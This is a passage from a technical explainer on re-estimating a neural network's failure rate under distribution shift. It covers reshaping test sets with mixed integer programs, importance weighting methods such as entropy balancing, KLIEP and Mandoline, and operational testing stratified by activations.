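In operation, both neurons split the inputs evenly. The test cases already match this for neuron 2, but neuron 1 has 40 too many in bin 0 (taking ε as zero for simplicity). If the engineer removed all 40 from the largest group, neuron 1 would match, but neuron 2 would have 10 cases in one bin and 50 in the other. Removing 20 cases from each group in the top row instead leaves 30 cases in every bin of both neurons. The engineer can work this out by hand for two neurons, but needs an optimisation program for 20 neurons with many bins.

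### The constraint and its linear form

Cheng and colleagues state the task as a mixed integer linear program (MILP). A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. It becomes a mixed integer program if some variables must be whole numbers. Here each variable $r_k$ is 1 if test case $k$ is removed from the set and 0 if it stays.

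Let $n$ be the number of test cases, $c_{ij}$ the number that fall in bin $j$ of neuron $i$, $R$ the total number of removals, and $R_{ij}$ the number of removals from that bin. Both $R$ and $R_{ij}$ are sums of the yes/no variables. The program minimises $R$ subject to

$$-\epsilon \;\le\; h_i^{op}(j) - \frac{c_{ij} - R_{ij}}{n - R} \;\le\; \epsilon$$

for every neuron $i$ and bin $j$. The fraction is the bin's share of the remaining cases. It is not linear, because variables appear both above and below the line. But $n - R$, the size of the remaining set, is the same in every constraint and is positive as long as any case remains. Multiplying by it gives

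$$\big(h_i^{op}(j) - \epsilon\big)(n - R) \;\le\; c_{ij} - R_{ij} \;\le\; \big(h_i^{op}(j) + \epsilon\big)(n - R).$$

The operational shares, ε, $n$ and the original counts are known, so both inequalities are now linear in the yes/no variables. Twenty neurons with 16 bins each give 640 inequalities. The same step would not work for the KL measure, because its logarithm stays nonlinear.

In the two-bin example, write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the removals from each bin. The upper limit for bin A becomes

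$$80 - r_A \le 0.52\,(100 - r_A - r_B), \quad\text{or}\quad 0.48\,r_A - 0.52\,r_B \ge 28.$$

Removing cases from bin B makes this harder to satisfy, so the best choice is $r_B = 0$, which requires $r_A \ge 58.33$. An MILP solver typically starts this way, by ignoring the whole-number requirement. Since at least 58.33 removals are needed, no set of fewer than 59 can work, and any valid set of 59 is optimal. In larger problems, a gap usually remains between such a bound and the best set found so far. The solver then picks a variable $r_k$ and computes one bound with $r_k = 0$ and another with $r_k = 1$. This splitting can continue for a long time.

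Multiplying by $n - R$ allows the program to remove every test case, because all three parts of the linear inequality are then zero and the constraint holds. Suppose that 5% of operational inputs fall in a bin with no test cases and ε is 0.01. No non-empty subset of the test cases can match, so the only solution is to remove them all. The published version has no constraint against this. An engineer can add one by requiring $n - R$ to be at least the smallest number of cases on which the SPI would be worth computing. In this example, the solver then reports that no solution exists.

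The engineer may also limit which cases the solver can remove. Each candidate for removal adds one yes/no variable, so a shorter list makes the program smaller, but a list that is too short makes it unsolvable. If only 50 of the 80 cases in bin A were candidates, at least 30 would remain and A's share could not fall below 60%. The engineer must not choose candidates based on whether the network failed on them, since that would directly bias the new failure rate.

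### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians developed the same optimisation to compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. The two groups need to be similar in age, income and other characteristics, called covariates. *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014) finds the largest matched sample that satisfies a list of linear limits on the differences between the groups. According to *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024), researchers first used this technique to make an untreated group resemble a treated one, and have more recently used it to match a sample to summary statistics of a target population.

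Cohn and Zubizarreta (2021), in *Profile Matching for the Generalization and Personalization of Causal Inferences*, select the largest possible subset of each treatment group whose averages lie within a tolerance of such a target. They multiply out the constraint in the same way as Cheng and colleagues. If each covariate records whether a case falls in bin $j$ of neuron $i$, and the targets are the operational shares, the two problems are identical, since keeping as many cases as possible means removing as few as possible. An engineer could therefore use Cohn and Zubizarreta's free R software instead of writing a new program. They also point out that results from a subset are easier to explain and plot than results from a weighted sample. A reshaped test set is an ordinary list of images, so anyone can look through the remaining failures.

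### How hard the optimisation is

Two papers study closely related problems. *Network Flow Methods for the Minimum Covariates Imbalance Problem* (Hochbaum and Rao, 2020) considers how to choose a fixed number of cases from one group so that their counts in every category are as close as possible to those of another group. *Algorithms and Complexity for Variants of Covariates Fine Balance* (Hochbaum, Levin and Rao, 2020) considers how to choose cases from both groups to get the largest selection with exactly equal counts. Both problems are trivial with one categorical variable and can be solved efficiently with two, but they are NP-hard with three or more, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

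A neuron with bins is a categorical variable of this kind. With two neurons, each test case is like a pipe from its bin for neuron 1 to its bin for neuron 2. Keeping the case sends one unit of water through the pipe, and the required counts limit how much water can pass through each bin. Fast algorithms solve such flow problems in whole numbers, so no test case has to be split. The same method should work for matching within ε. Once the engineer fixes how many cases to keep, the tolerance sets a lower and an upper count for each bin, and a flow algorithm can check whether a suitable set exists. The engineer can find the largest such set by trying each size from $n$ downwards until one works.

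This representation does not extend to a third neuron, because each case would have to connect three bins at once. Hochbaum and Rao prove that the problem is then hard by starting from a known hard problem, choosing triples from a given list so that every element appears exactly once. The triples become cases, and their elements become categories of three variables. These proofs do not directly cover matching within ε, and they concern the worst instances, not typical ones. But they make it unlikely that anyone will find a method that is fast for every test set and every choice of neurons.

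Hochbaum and Rao also observe that cases in the same combination of categories affect balance identically, so the solver only has to find how many cases to keep from each combination. In the two-bin example, this replaces 100 yes/no variables with two whole numbers. The saving would probably be small with 20 neurons, since few test cases would share all 20 bins.

### More than one smallest set

Interchangeable cases make the program smaller, but they also make the SPI ambiguous. In the two-bin example, there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose which 59 of bin A's 80 cases to remove, and all of them give the same histogram and are equally good solutions. About 26% of them keep bin A's failure and give a rate of 14.6%, and the others give 12.2%. The optimisation doesn't use the labels, so the result may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the cases in a file.

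Cheng and colleagues do not examine this ambiguity, but a small extension of their program can measure it. Let $R^*$ be the smallest number of removals, found by the original program, and let $y_k$ be 1 if the network fails on case $k$ and 0 otherwise. The engineer then runs two more optimisations, which find the minimum and the maximum of

$$\frac{1}{n - R^*}\sum_k y_k\,(1 - r_k)$$

subject to the same limits on every bin and to the condition that exactly $R^*$ cases leave. The denominator is now a constant, so both are ordinary MILPs. They return the lowest and the highest SPI over all the smallest removal sets, which are 12.2% and 14.6% in the example. If a target lies between the two, the solver's arbitrary choice decides whether the network passes.

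Morucci and Rudin (2020), in *Matching Bounds*, apply this idea to treatment effects. They use two mixed integer programs to find the smallest and largest estimates that any equally well-balanced match could produce. To show that the choice of match matters in practice, they repeated the analyses of ten political science papers with several common matching methods. For about 90% of the hypothesis tests, at least one method gave a statistically significant result and another did not. For about 62%, the methods disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. The methods also differed somewhat in balance, so having several equally good matches explains only part of the disagreement.

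Morucci and Rudin argue against considering only the best-balanced match, since a slightly different sample would have produced a different optimum. They propose considering every match above a justified level of quality. For a failure rate, this can give too wide a range. Suppose the engineer accepts any set in the two-bin example that has at least 35 cases and matches within ε = 0.02. The failure rate can then be anything from 5.7% to 17.1%, because the optimisation may now discard failures in bin B and keep the successes. The lower end is below the original 6%. The range describes what a deliberately one-sided selection could achieve and is not a confidence interval.

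Choosing at random among the interchangeable cases, and averaging the failure rate over many choices, removes the arbitrariness in the two-bin example. Weighting the cases gives a similar average directly. Neither method helps if the smallest sets of removals also differ in how they combine the bins of several neurons. Suppose three neurons respond to darkness, rain and crowds respectively. The test set contains 30 night cases, all dry and uncrowded, and 120 day cases, of which 30 are rainy and crowded, 30 only rainy, 30 only crowded and 30 neither. In operation, 50% of inputs are dark, 25% rainy and 25% crowded. With ε close to zero, the largest matching set consists of the 30 night cases and 30 day cases, of which 15 have to be rainy and 15 crowded. If the network fails on 40% of cases that are both rainy and crowded, and on no others, the failure rate is about 10% when the 15 rainy cases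 are also the crowded ones, and zero when no case is both. Both sets require 90 removals and match all three histograms.

Cohn and Zubizarreta state that matching averages is enough to avoid this problem if the outcome is linear in the matched quantities. For bins, this means that each neuron's bin adds its own fixed amount to the probability of failure, regardless of the other neurons' bins. Every matching set then has the same expected failure rate, apart from the differences that ε permits. The example violates this condition because rain is dangerous only when there is a crowd. An engineer can look for such combinations in the labelled test set and add a histogram for the pair of neurons, if the vehicle recorded the pair in operation.

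### The MNIST study

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST digits. They trained a network and built test sets in which 7, 8 and 9 each made up about 20%, while 1 to 5 were rare. A separate set of 5,300 images, with far fewer 7s, 8s and 9s, served as the operational data. They monitored 20 neurons near the output, with a bin width of 1 and ε = 0.01.

The solver was allowed to remove between 7,000 and 20,000 cases, depending on the run. MNIST's test set has only 10,000 images, so the larger runs must have used training images or repeated some images; the paper does not say which. Google's OR-Tools, a free collection of optimisation programs, usually found the smallest removal set in less than 15 minutes on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. That is slow for a computation on board a vehicle, but fast enough for an engineer who re-evaluates a network weekly or monthly.

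To judge the result, they added up the differences between each digit's share of the operational set and its share of the reshaped set for every experiment. They then did the same with the original test set in place of the reshaped one. In most experiments, the reshaped set was closer to the operational set. They conclude that an SPI estimate based on the reshaped set "can be more precise". They show the results in a scatter plot and do not report an average improvement.

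The study shows that the optimisation runs at this scale and that matching activations can recover a change in class frequencies without access to the operational labels. It does not show that the new SPI is accurate, because Cheng and colleagues never computed it. All MNIST images have labels, so they could have compared the network's error rates on the original test set, the reshaped set and the operational set. If the error rate on the reshaped set had been closer to the operational rate than the original rate was, that would have been direct evidence for the method.

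If the reshaped set has the right proportion of every digit, and the network's error rate for each digit is the same as in operation, then the overall error rate is right too. But the solver chooses which 7s to remove, and the class proportions don't show whether it has kept too many clear ones or too many hard ones. A network that misreads 1% of digits makes only about 50 errors in 5,000 images, so keeping or removing ten of the misread images changes the error rate by about a fifth.

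Cheng and colleagues created the shift by changing how often each digit occurs, which also made the task easier. This is label shift, although for clear digits it is close to covariate shift as well. Neurons near the output of a digit classifier learn to tell digits apart, so their histograms depend strongly on the digit frequencies, and matching the histograms should bring the class proportions closer almost automatically. Those neurons might barely respond to a change in lighting or pen thickness, and because such a change would leave the digit frequencies the same, comparing class proportions could not show whether the reshaping had worked.

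Cohn and Zubizarreta simulated a medical trial and measured the error in the estimated treatment effect. They drew about 750 trial participants from a group of 1,500 and estimated the effect for the whole group, which was zero. When the participants differed strongly from the group, matching reduced the largest difference between their average characteristics from about 1 standard deviation to less than 0.05, and kept 194 participants on average. When the two were more alike, it kept 413. In the harder setting, the mean absolute error of the estimated effect was 0.12 if the outcome was a sum of the matched characteristics, and 0.97 if it was the square of such a sum. Some of this gap arises because the squared outcome also varies more. The simulation is only indirect support for re-estimating a failure rate. A treatment effect is a difference between two groups matched to the same target,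 so errors that the groups share cancel out, which can't happen with a failure rate because it comes from a single group.

### Limits stated by the paper, and later work

Cheng and colleagues call their experiments initial and say that the method needs more experience with complex real-world situations. Their main technical concern is the size of the optimisation. Each removable case adds a yes/no variable, which limits how many cases the solver can handle, and they say that solving has to become considerably faster. They suggest that a solver could use special rules for choosing which variable to split on, since all the constraints have the same form. They also suggest an approximation algorithm that could find a removal set slightly larger than the smallest. Using a slightly larger set would do little harm, because a few unnecessary removals hardly change the precision of the SPI and the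 smallest set is not necessarily the most representative.

They also propose changing test images, for example by darkening them. Each image would have its own limit on the size of the change, based on how much the network can tolerate. The altered images could add cases to bins that the original test set leaves nearly empty, but they would have to resemble what the camera records.

Cheng and colleagues presented the method at VSTTE 2023, a conference on software verification, and the proceedings came out in 2024. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a larger experiment or an independent replication.

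## Weighting test cases instead of removing them

Reshaping gives each test case a weight of either 0 (removed) or 1 (kept). Reweighting allows other weights, so every labelled case can stay in the test set while some count more than others. In the two-bin example, bin A holds 80% of the test cases but only 50% of operational inputs, so each of its cases gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Each case in bin B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The single failure in bin A then counts as 0.625 and the five in bin B count as 12.5, for a total of 13.125 failures in 100, or 13.1%. Reshaping gave either 12.2% or 14.6%, depending on which cases the solver happened to remove.

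### Plain and self-normalised estimates

The weighted average given with the weighting identity is the plain estimate, which divides the weighted sum of the losses by the number of test cases. The self-normalised estimate divides it by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat{R}_{norm} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of test case $i$ and $\ell_i$ its loss. The two estimates agree in the example because the weights add up to 100, but they can differ when the weights come from other data. For example, an engineer might derive the weights 0.625 and 2.5 from a large collection of images with an 80/20 split between bins A and B, then draw a test set from it that contains 70 cases from bin A and 30 from bin B. The weights then add up to 118.75, so a network that failed on every case would get a plain failure rate of 118.75% and a self-normalised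 rate of 100%. The self-normalised estimate also works when the weights are known only up to a common factor, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the test set grows.

The same weights also work for measures other than a failure rate. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), a paper on testing medical prediction models on new patient groups, points out that analysts can compute any performance metric on a weighted dataset and that many standard software libraries accept weights.

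### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an average less precise because the result depends more on some cases than on others. Suppose that every loss has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the weights are unrelated to the losses. The weighted average then has the variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while an unweighted average of $m$ cases has the variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

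$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the two-bin example, this is 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000/156.25 = 64, compared with the 41 cases that removal keeps. In the day and night example, it is about 2,650, compared with 1,694.

The formula can overstate the advantage of weighting, because it ignores where the failures are. In the two-bin example, the standard error of the failure rate is about 4.9 percentage points with either method. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 20 cases in bin B, and both methods use all of them. Weighting uses 59 more cases from bin A, where failures are rare and the rate is already fairly certain. The main benefit of weighting here is that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of which cases to remove.

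A few large weights can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 990 of 1,000 test cases have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50.5. The effective sample size is then 39, and each failure among those ten cases adds 5 percentage points to the weighted failure rate.

The operational histogram also has sampling error. In *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022) studied how to weight the participants of a medical trial to resemble a target population. They derived the bias and variance of this weighting for categorical variables, which include bins, and showed that the error depends on the sizes of both the trial and the sample from the target population. If the operational shares in the two-bin example came from 100 independent inputs, they would add an error of about 1.2 percentage points to the failure rate. With 5,300 inputs,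 the error would be below 0.2 points.

### Matching several histograms at once

With many neurons, finding the smallest set of test cases to remove is hard because each case must be either kept or removed. Weights can take any value, so the corresponding problem is convex and standard algorithms can solve it efficiently. One weighting method, entropy balancing, finds the weights closest to equal, as measured by KL divergence, for which the weighted averages of chosen quantities match their targets. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) lists it among the ways to make one group of patients resemble another.

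For activation histograms, the targets are the operational shares $h_i^{op}(j)$. The resulting weights have the form

$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \delta_{i,\,b_i(k)}\Big),$$

where $b_i(k)$ is the bin that test case $k$ falls in for neuron $i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is a number that the algorithm fits for each bin. Each neuron therefore multiplies the weight by its own factor. The calculation needs the test cases and the operational histograms, but no individual operational activations.

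In the earlier example of three neurons that respond to darkness, rain and crowds, reshaping could give a failure rate of about 10% or zero, depending on how often the remaining cases combined rain with a crowd. Entropy balancing gives each of the 30 night cases a weight of 2.5 and each of the 120 day cases a weight of 0.625. All three histograms then match, the failure rate is 5%, and the effective sample size is 96, compared with the 60 cases that removal keeps. The 5% is correct if rain and crowds coincide on operational days as often as they do in the daytime test cases, which the three histograms do not show.

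### Learning the density ratio from individual activations

If the operator stores a row of activations for each operational input, an algorithm can learn weights that depend on combinations of neurons. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) summarises the usual methods, which estimate the density ratio directly instead of estimating each density and then dividing.

The simplest method trains a classifier to tell operational cases from test cases. If the classifier gives the activations $z$ a probability $P(op \mid z)$ of being operational, Bayes' rule turns this into a weight:

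$$w(z) = \frac{P(op \mid z)}{1 - P(op \mid z)} \cdot \frac{n_{test}}{n_{op}}.$$

Suppose the two-bin example has 400 operational inputs, with 200 in each bin. Bin A also contains 80 test cases, so the odds of being operational are 200/80 = 2.5. Multiplying by 100/400, the ratio of test cases to operational inputs, gives the weight 0.625, as before. Bin B contains 20 test cases, so its odds are 10 and its weight is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. With many neurons, a flexible classifier may learn to recognise individual cases and produce extreme odds, so it is safer to fit the classifier on data that the engineer does not use to compute the SPI.

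Kernel mean matching skips the classifier and chooses the weights themselves. A kernel $k(z,z')$ is a function that measures how similar two rows of activations are. The method minimises

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, k(z_i,z_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,l} w_i\, k(z_i,z'_l),$$

where $z_i$ are the $n$ test cases and $z'_l$ the $m$ operational cases. The second term rewards weight on test cases that resemble many operational ones, and the first discourages putting too much weight on test cases that resemble each other. Up to a constant, the expression is the squared distance between the weighted average of the test cases and the average of the operational cases, after the kernel has mapped both into a space of features.

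Two further methods fit a function $r(z)$ to the density ratio. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) multiplies the test distribution by $r$ and minimises the KL divergence between the operational distribution and the result. In practice, it maximises the average of $\ln r$ over the operational cases while keeping the average of $r$ over the test cases equal to 1. Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared difference between $r$ and the true ratio. The true ratio is unknown, but after expanding the square, the only terms that depend on $r$ are its average over the operational cases and the average of $r^2$ over the test cases, which an engineer can calculate.

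The features these methods use determine which data they require. If $\ln r$ in KLIEP is a sum of one number for each bin, the method needs only the share of operational cases in each bin, and it gives the same result as entropy balancing. Least-squares fitting also needs only these shares if $r$ itself is such a sum, but it can then produce negative weights.

| Method | Operational data it needs |
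|---|---|
| Classifier using several neurons | individual activations |
| Kernel mean matching with a general kernel | individual activations |
| Kernel mean matching on bins | histograms |
| KLIEP or least-squares fitting on bins | histograms |
| KLIEP or least-squares fitting with kernels | individual activations |

### Very large weights

For a large test set, the effective sample size approaches $n/\mathbb{E}_{test}[w^2]$. If a neuron's activation is normally distributed and its mean is one standard deviation higher in operation than in the test, then $\mathbb{E}_{test}[w^2] = e$, or about 2.7, and the effective sample size is about 37% of $n$. If ten independent neurons all shift by this much, the expectation is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and even 10,000 test cases are too few for a useful estimate. Matching more neurons captures more kinds of change but can sharply reduce the effective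 sample size.

Weights can still be usable when they have no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and operational inputs have the density $-\ln x$. The density ratio becomes infinite as $x$ approaches 0, but the average of its square over the test inputs is only 2, so the effective sample size is half the number of test cases.

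To estimate such ratios, Liu and colleagues compare the operational distribution with a mixture of both distributions. If the mixture takes a share $\alpha$ from operation, the relative ratio is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\, w(x) + 1 - \alpha},$$

which can never exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 2.5 becomes 1.43 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 1.998. Their method estimates $\phi$, cuts off the highest values and converts the result back into ordinary weights. They prove how fast the error shrinks as the samples grow, but the application is training a regression model, and the work is theoretical.

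Another remedy raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the two-bin example, $\lambda = 0.5$ increases the effective sample size from 64 to 90 but lowers the estimated failure rate from 13.1% to 9.2%. With only two bins, this remedy always moves the estimate towards the test rate, so the SPI is too optimistic if operation is more dangerous than the test. With more bins, the error can go in either direction. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) uses such powers to train linear regression models and averages the models for several values of $\lambda$. A small bias can be worth accepting there because it may reduce the total prediction error, but a safety figure needs at least a warning that the bias may make it too optimistic.

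### Mandoline

Chen and colleagues' method, Mandoline, weights test cases by properties the user chooses instead of by everything that has changed. The user writes slicing functions, each of which checks whether an input has a certain property, such as whether an image is blurry or a sentence contains the word "not". The method then computes the density ratio from the results of these checks alone.

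Chen and colleagues divide the properties of an input into four groups: relevant properties that shift and that the slices capture ($g$), relevant properties that shift but that the user has overlooked ($u$), properties that shift but do not affect the task, and properties that do not shift. They prove that weights based on $g$ and $u$ are enough:

$$R_{op} = \mathbb{E}_{test}\left[\frac{p_{op}(g,u)}{p_{test}(g,u)}\,\ell\right].$$

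If the user has not overlooked any relevant property, weights based on the slices give the right answer, even if the other properties change completely. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data containing an irrelevant feature that was present in every operational case but in few test cases. As the feature became rarer in the test set, the classifier-based weights eventually did worse than no correction. Mandoline, which did not use the feature, had a relative error of 0.01.

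With $k$ slices, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of answers, many of which may not occur in the test set. Mandoline therefore assumes a simpler form for the weights, $w(g) \propto \exp(\delta^\top \phi(g))$, where $\phi(g)$ lists the answers, coded as +1 and −1, along with the products of any pairs that the user considers dependent. It finds $\delta$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{op}\big[\delta^\top \phi(g)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{test}\big[\exp(\delta^\top \phi(g))\big].$$

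At the maximum, the weighted test set matches the operational data in the share of each slice and the average of each listed product. Because this is again KLIEP, counts of the slices and of the listed pairs are enough. Mandoline fits the weights on half of the labelled cases and computes the performance figure on the other half.

Slicing functions make mistakes, so users can supply a 2 × 2 table for each one, giving the probability of each true answer for each recorded answer. The test and operational data have separate tables. Mandoline then averages the weights over the possible true answers. Suppose 90% of the test images marked as dark were really taken at night, as were 5% of the unmarked ones. With true weights of 6 for night and 0.44 for day, a marked image gets a weight of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 5.4, and an unmarked one gets 0.72. On artificial data, this correction gave better estimates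 than treating the noisy answers as true.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$|R_{op} - \hat{R}| \;\le\; \int \big|p_{op}(u \mid g) - p_{test}(u \mid g)\big|\,p_{op}(g)\,dx \;+\; rM\sum_{i=1}^{k'} e_i \;+\; \hat{M}(c+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\beta)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the change in overlooked properties, which the user cannot measure. The second covers the $k'$ slices with wrong reliability tables. In it, $e_i$ grows with the error in the tables for slice $i$, $M$ is the largest true weight, and $r$ is a factor that equals 1 if all the tables are right. The third is the sampling error, where $\hat{M}$ is the largest estimated weight and $c$ is a constant that depends on the losses. If the slices are complete and correct, the first two terms are zero and the estimate converges to the true figure. But the bound is too loose for most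 safety figures. In the day and night example, with 10,000 cases, a largest weight of 6 and 95% probability, the third term is at least 12.6 percentage points, while the miss rate is 2.6%.

### Experiments with Mandoline

The experiments measured how far the estimated accuracy was from the true accuracy on labelled target data. In the first, networks classified photographs of faces as male or female. Only 1% of the source images were blurry, compared with 30% of the target images. One network was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones, so its overall accuracy fell from 97.4% on the source images to 95.6% on the target images. With the label "blurry" as the only slice, Mandoline's average error was 0.16 percentage points. Classifier-based weights were off by 0.53 points, and both kernel mean matching and least-squares fitting by 1.76, slightly worse than the 1.74 with no correction.

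A second experiment estimated accuracy at detecting toxic comments after a change in how often the comments mentioned eight identity groups. The classifier-based weights had the smallest error, 0.03 points, compared with 0.12 for Mandoline and 1.62 without correction. Mandoline did no worse when simple keyword searches replaced the human annotations, with an error of 0.10 points.

In both cases, the experimenters knew what had changed. A harder test used natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The source sentences came from one genre and the target sentences from many. The slices used only the class the network predicted and how uncertain its output was. Across eight networks, Mandoline's average error was 3.6 points, compared with 6.2 without correction and between 5.5 and 6.4 for the other weighting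 methods. Mandoline's largest error was 5.9 points, while the largest errors of the other weighting methods ranged from 14.6 to 17.9.

The choice of slices can matter more than the method for computing the ratio. Chen and colleagues tested this on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. In the source data, the second sentence of such a pair nearly always followed from the first, but in HANS it did so in half of the pairs. They added 1% of HANS to the source set so that it contained suitable cases to weight. With one slice for shared words, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Slices for negation, sentence structure and the network's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a classifier trained to separate the two datasets reduced it to 0.6, while that classifier's weights alone gave 1.2.

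These are good results for accuracy figures, but an error of 3.6 points would make an estimate of a 1% miss rate useless. The errors of 0.16 points or less came from experiments in which the slices covered every change the experimenters introduced.

### Slices or activations

A bin of an activation histogram is a slice, since an activation either lies in the bin's interval or doesn't. An engineer could therefore combine activation bins with slices for the time of day, the state of the windscreen wipers or the network's uncertainty. However, Mandoline's model lets each slice depend on at most one other, whereas each bin of a neuron depends on all the neuron's other bins, because an activation can fall in only one. Fitting the exponential weights directly, without the correction for noisy slices, would suit bins better.

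Slices defined by people are easier to check and can leave out changes that do not affect performance, which keeps the estimate much more precise. Suppose the edge of a new camera housing is visible in 10% of test images and 50% of operational images, regardless of the time of day, and has no effect on detection. If a monitored neuron responds to the edge, images that show it get 5 times the weight they would otherwise have, and the others get 0.56 times. The estimate stays correct on average, but the effective sample size in the day and night example falls from about 2,650 to about 950.

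Activations have the advantage that nobody has to anticipate the change. A user who has never thought of fog will not write a slice for it, but some neurons may respond to it anyway. The vehicle must also be able to evaluate a slice during operation, which is easy for the time of day but hard for a property that only a person can recognise. However, an engineer cannot easily tell which kinds of change a set of 20 neurons would miss.

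### Current work on activations and partly labelled data

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, study weights in a latent space, meaning a shorter list of numbers that a network computes from the input, much like the activations of a monitored layer. Write $z$ for this list. If $z$ keeps all the information about the correct answer that the input $x$ contains, the weight $w(z)$ is the average of $w(x)$ over all test inputs with the same $z$. For a fixed network whose output depends only on $z$, they prove that

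$$\mathrm{Var}_{test}[w(x)\,\ell] - \mathrm{Var}_{test}[w(z)\,\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{test}\big[\ell^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{test}(w(x) \mid z)\big] \ge 0.$$

Averaging removes the part of the weights that is unrelated to the task, as in the camera housing example. This result applies directly to evaluation. But if $z$ loses relevant information, an error can remain no matter how large the test set is.

Their experiments tested weighting during training. They learned a representation from labelled source data, used a classifier to estimate the density ratio in that representation, and trained a predictor on the weighted cases. On six datasets, this gave a higher average accuracy than three variants without latent weights. On an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes, accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 81.6% for weights based on the original inputs and 84.8% for no weights. Both alternatives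 used the same kind of learned representation. On photographs of objects from four sources, the gain was smaller, with accuracies of 68.9%, 67.2% and 66.7% in the same order. With networks already trained on a large image collection, the method did worse than ordinary unweighted training on three of four targets. These results measure the accuracy of predictors trained with weights, not how accurately the weights would estimate an existing network's failure rate.

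Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) used activations to weight test cases in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*. A fixed network assigned 1,620 ten-second recordings to 15 types of scene. They pretended that only 50 to 1,550 of the recordings had labels, chose these in five ways, and weighted them to resemble the whole set. They estimated the weights from the 100 activations in the second-to-last layer, using three methods. The first was logistic regression, a simple classifier, and the second used distances to the nearest neighbours. The third was kernel density estimation, which models the densities of the labelled recordings and the whole set separately. That method was unstable in 100 dimensions, so they first compressed the activations to eight numbers for it.

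No method was best in every case. When the labelled recordings were chosen to be as different from each other as possible, the unweighted accuracy was too low, and logistic regression corrected it almost completely with 300 labels or fewer. When they were typical members of clusters, logistic regression gave estimates well above the true accuracy, while the other two methods stayed close to it. When they were the recordings the network was least certain about, no method corrected the bias, probably because the labelled set contained hardly any easy recordings to weight up. The study was also an easier test than one involving a change of season or location, because the labelled recordings came from the same collection as the rest and the link between sounds and scenes could not have changed.

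Labels can also be missing because of earlier decisions, for instance when a hospital records an outcome only for patients who had a certain examination. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed an error estimate that corrects for both these missing labels and covariate shift. On intensive care records, it tracked a prediction model's true error more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two. A test set of driving images would have the same problem if engineers had labelled mainly the frames that an earlier rule had selected.

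## Labelling a few operational cases chosen by their activations

Reshaping and reweighting reuse the labels of the old test set. If the operator can keep some operational inputs, people can label a few of them and measure the failure rate directly. Software engineers call this operational testing, which means running a program on inputs from its actual use to estimate how often it fails there. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to test a purchased network on its own MRI images, where confirming a single diagnosis may take a biopsy. When labels are that hard to get, it matters which cases the hospital chooses to label.

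The simplest choice is a random sample. With a miss rate of 2.6%, a random sample of 200 pedestrians contains about five misses, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. (In practice the engineer would sample camera frames and have people mark every pedestrian in them.)

### Why grouping similar cases reduces the variance

Let $y$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be something the engineer can observe without a label, such as an activation. The law of total variance splits the variance of $y$ into two parts:

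$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid Z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid Z]\big).$$

The first term is the average variance among cases with the same $Z$, and the second is the variance of the failure rate between values of $Z$. Both contribute to the variance of an estimate from a random sample, which may by chance contain too many cases from a dangerous group. If the engineer instead samples each group in exact proportion to its share of operational cases, the second term disappears.

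How much this helps depends on how well $Z$ predicts failure. In the day and night example, with 60% of pedestrians at night, the total variance is 0.0253. The difference between day and night accounts for only 0.0003 of it, so fixing the share of night cases would reduce the variance by about 1%. Suppose instead that a better $Z$ picks out 5% of the cases, and the network misses 48% of those and 0.2% of the rest. The overall miss rate is again about 2.6%, but fixing the shares now reduces the variance by 43%.

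The engineer can gain more precision by labelling extra cases from the group whose outcomes vary most and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of operational cases. With 200 labels, the best split is 74 from the risky 5% and 126 from the rest, which reduces the variance to about 18% of its value under random sampling. This requires a good guess about where the failures are.

### Stratifying by confidence

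An obvious way to choose cases is by the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. Li and colleagues sorted the operational cases by confidence and split them into the top 80%, the next 10% and the bottom 10%. They took 20% of the cases to label from the top group and 40% from each of the other two.

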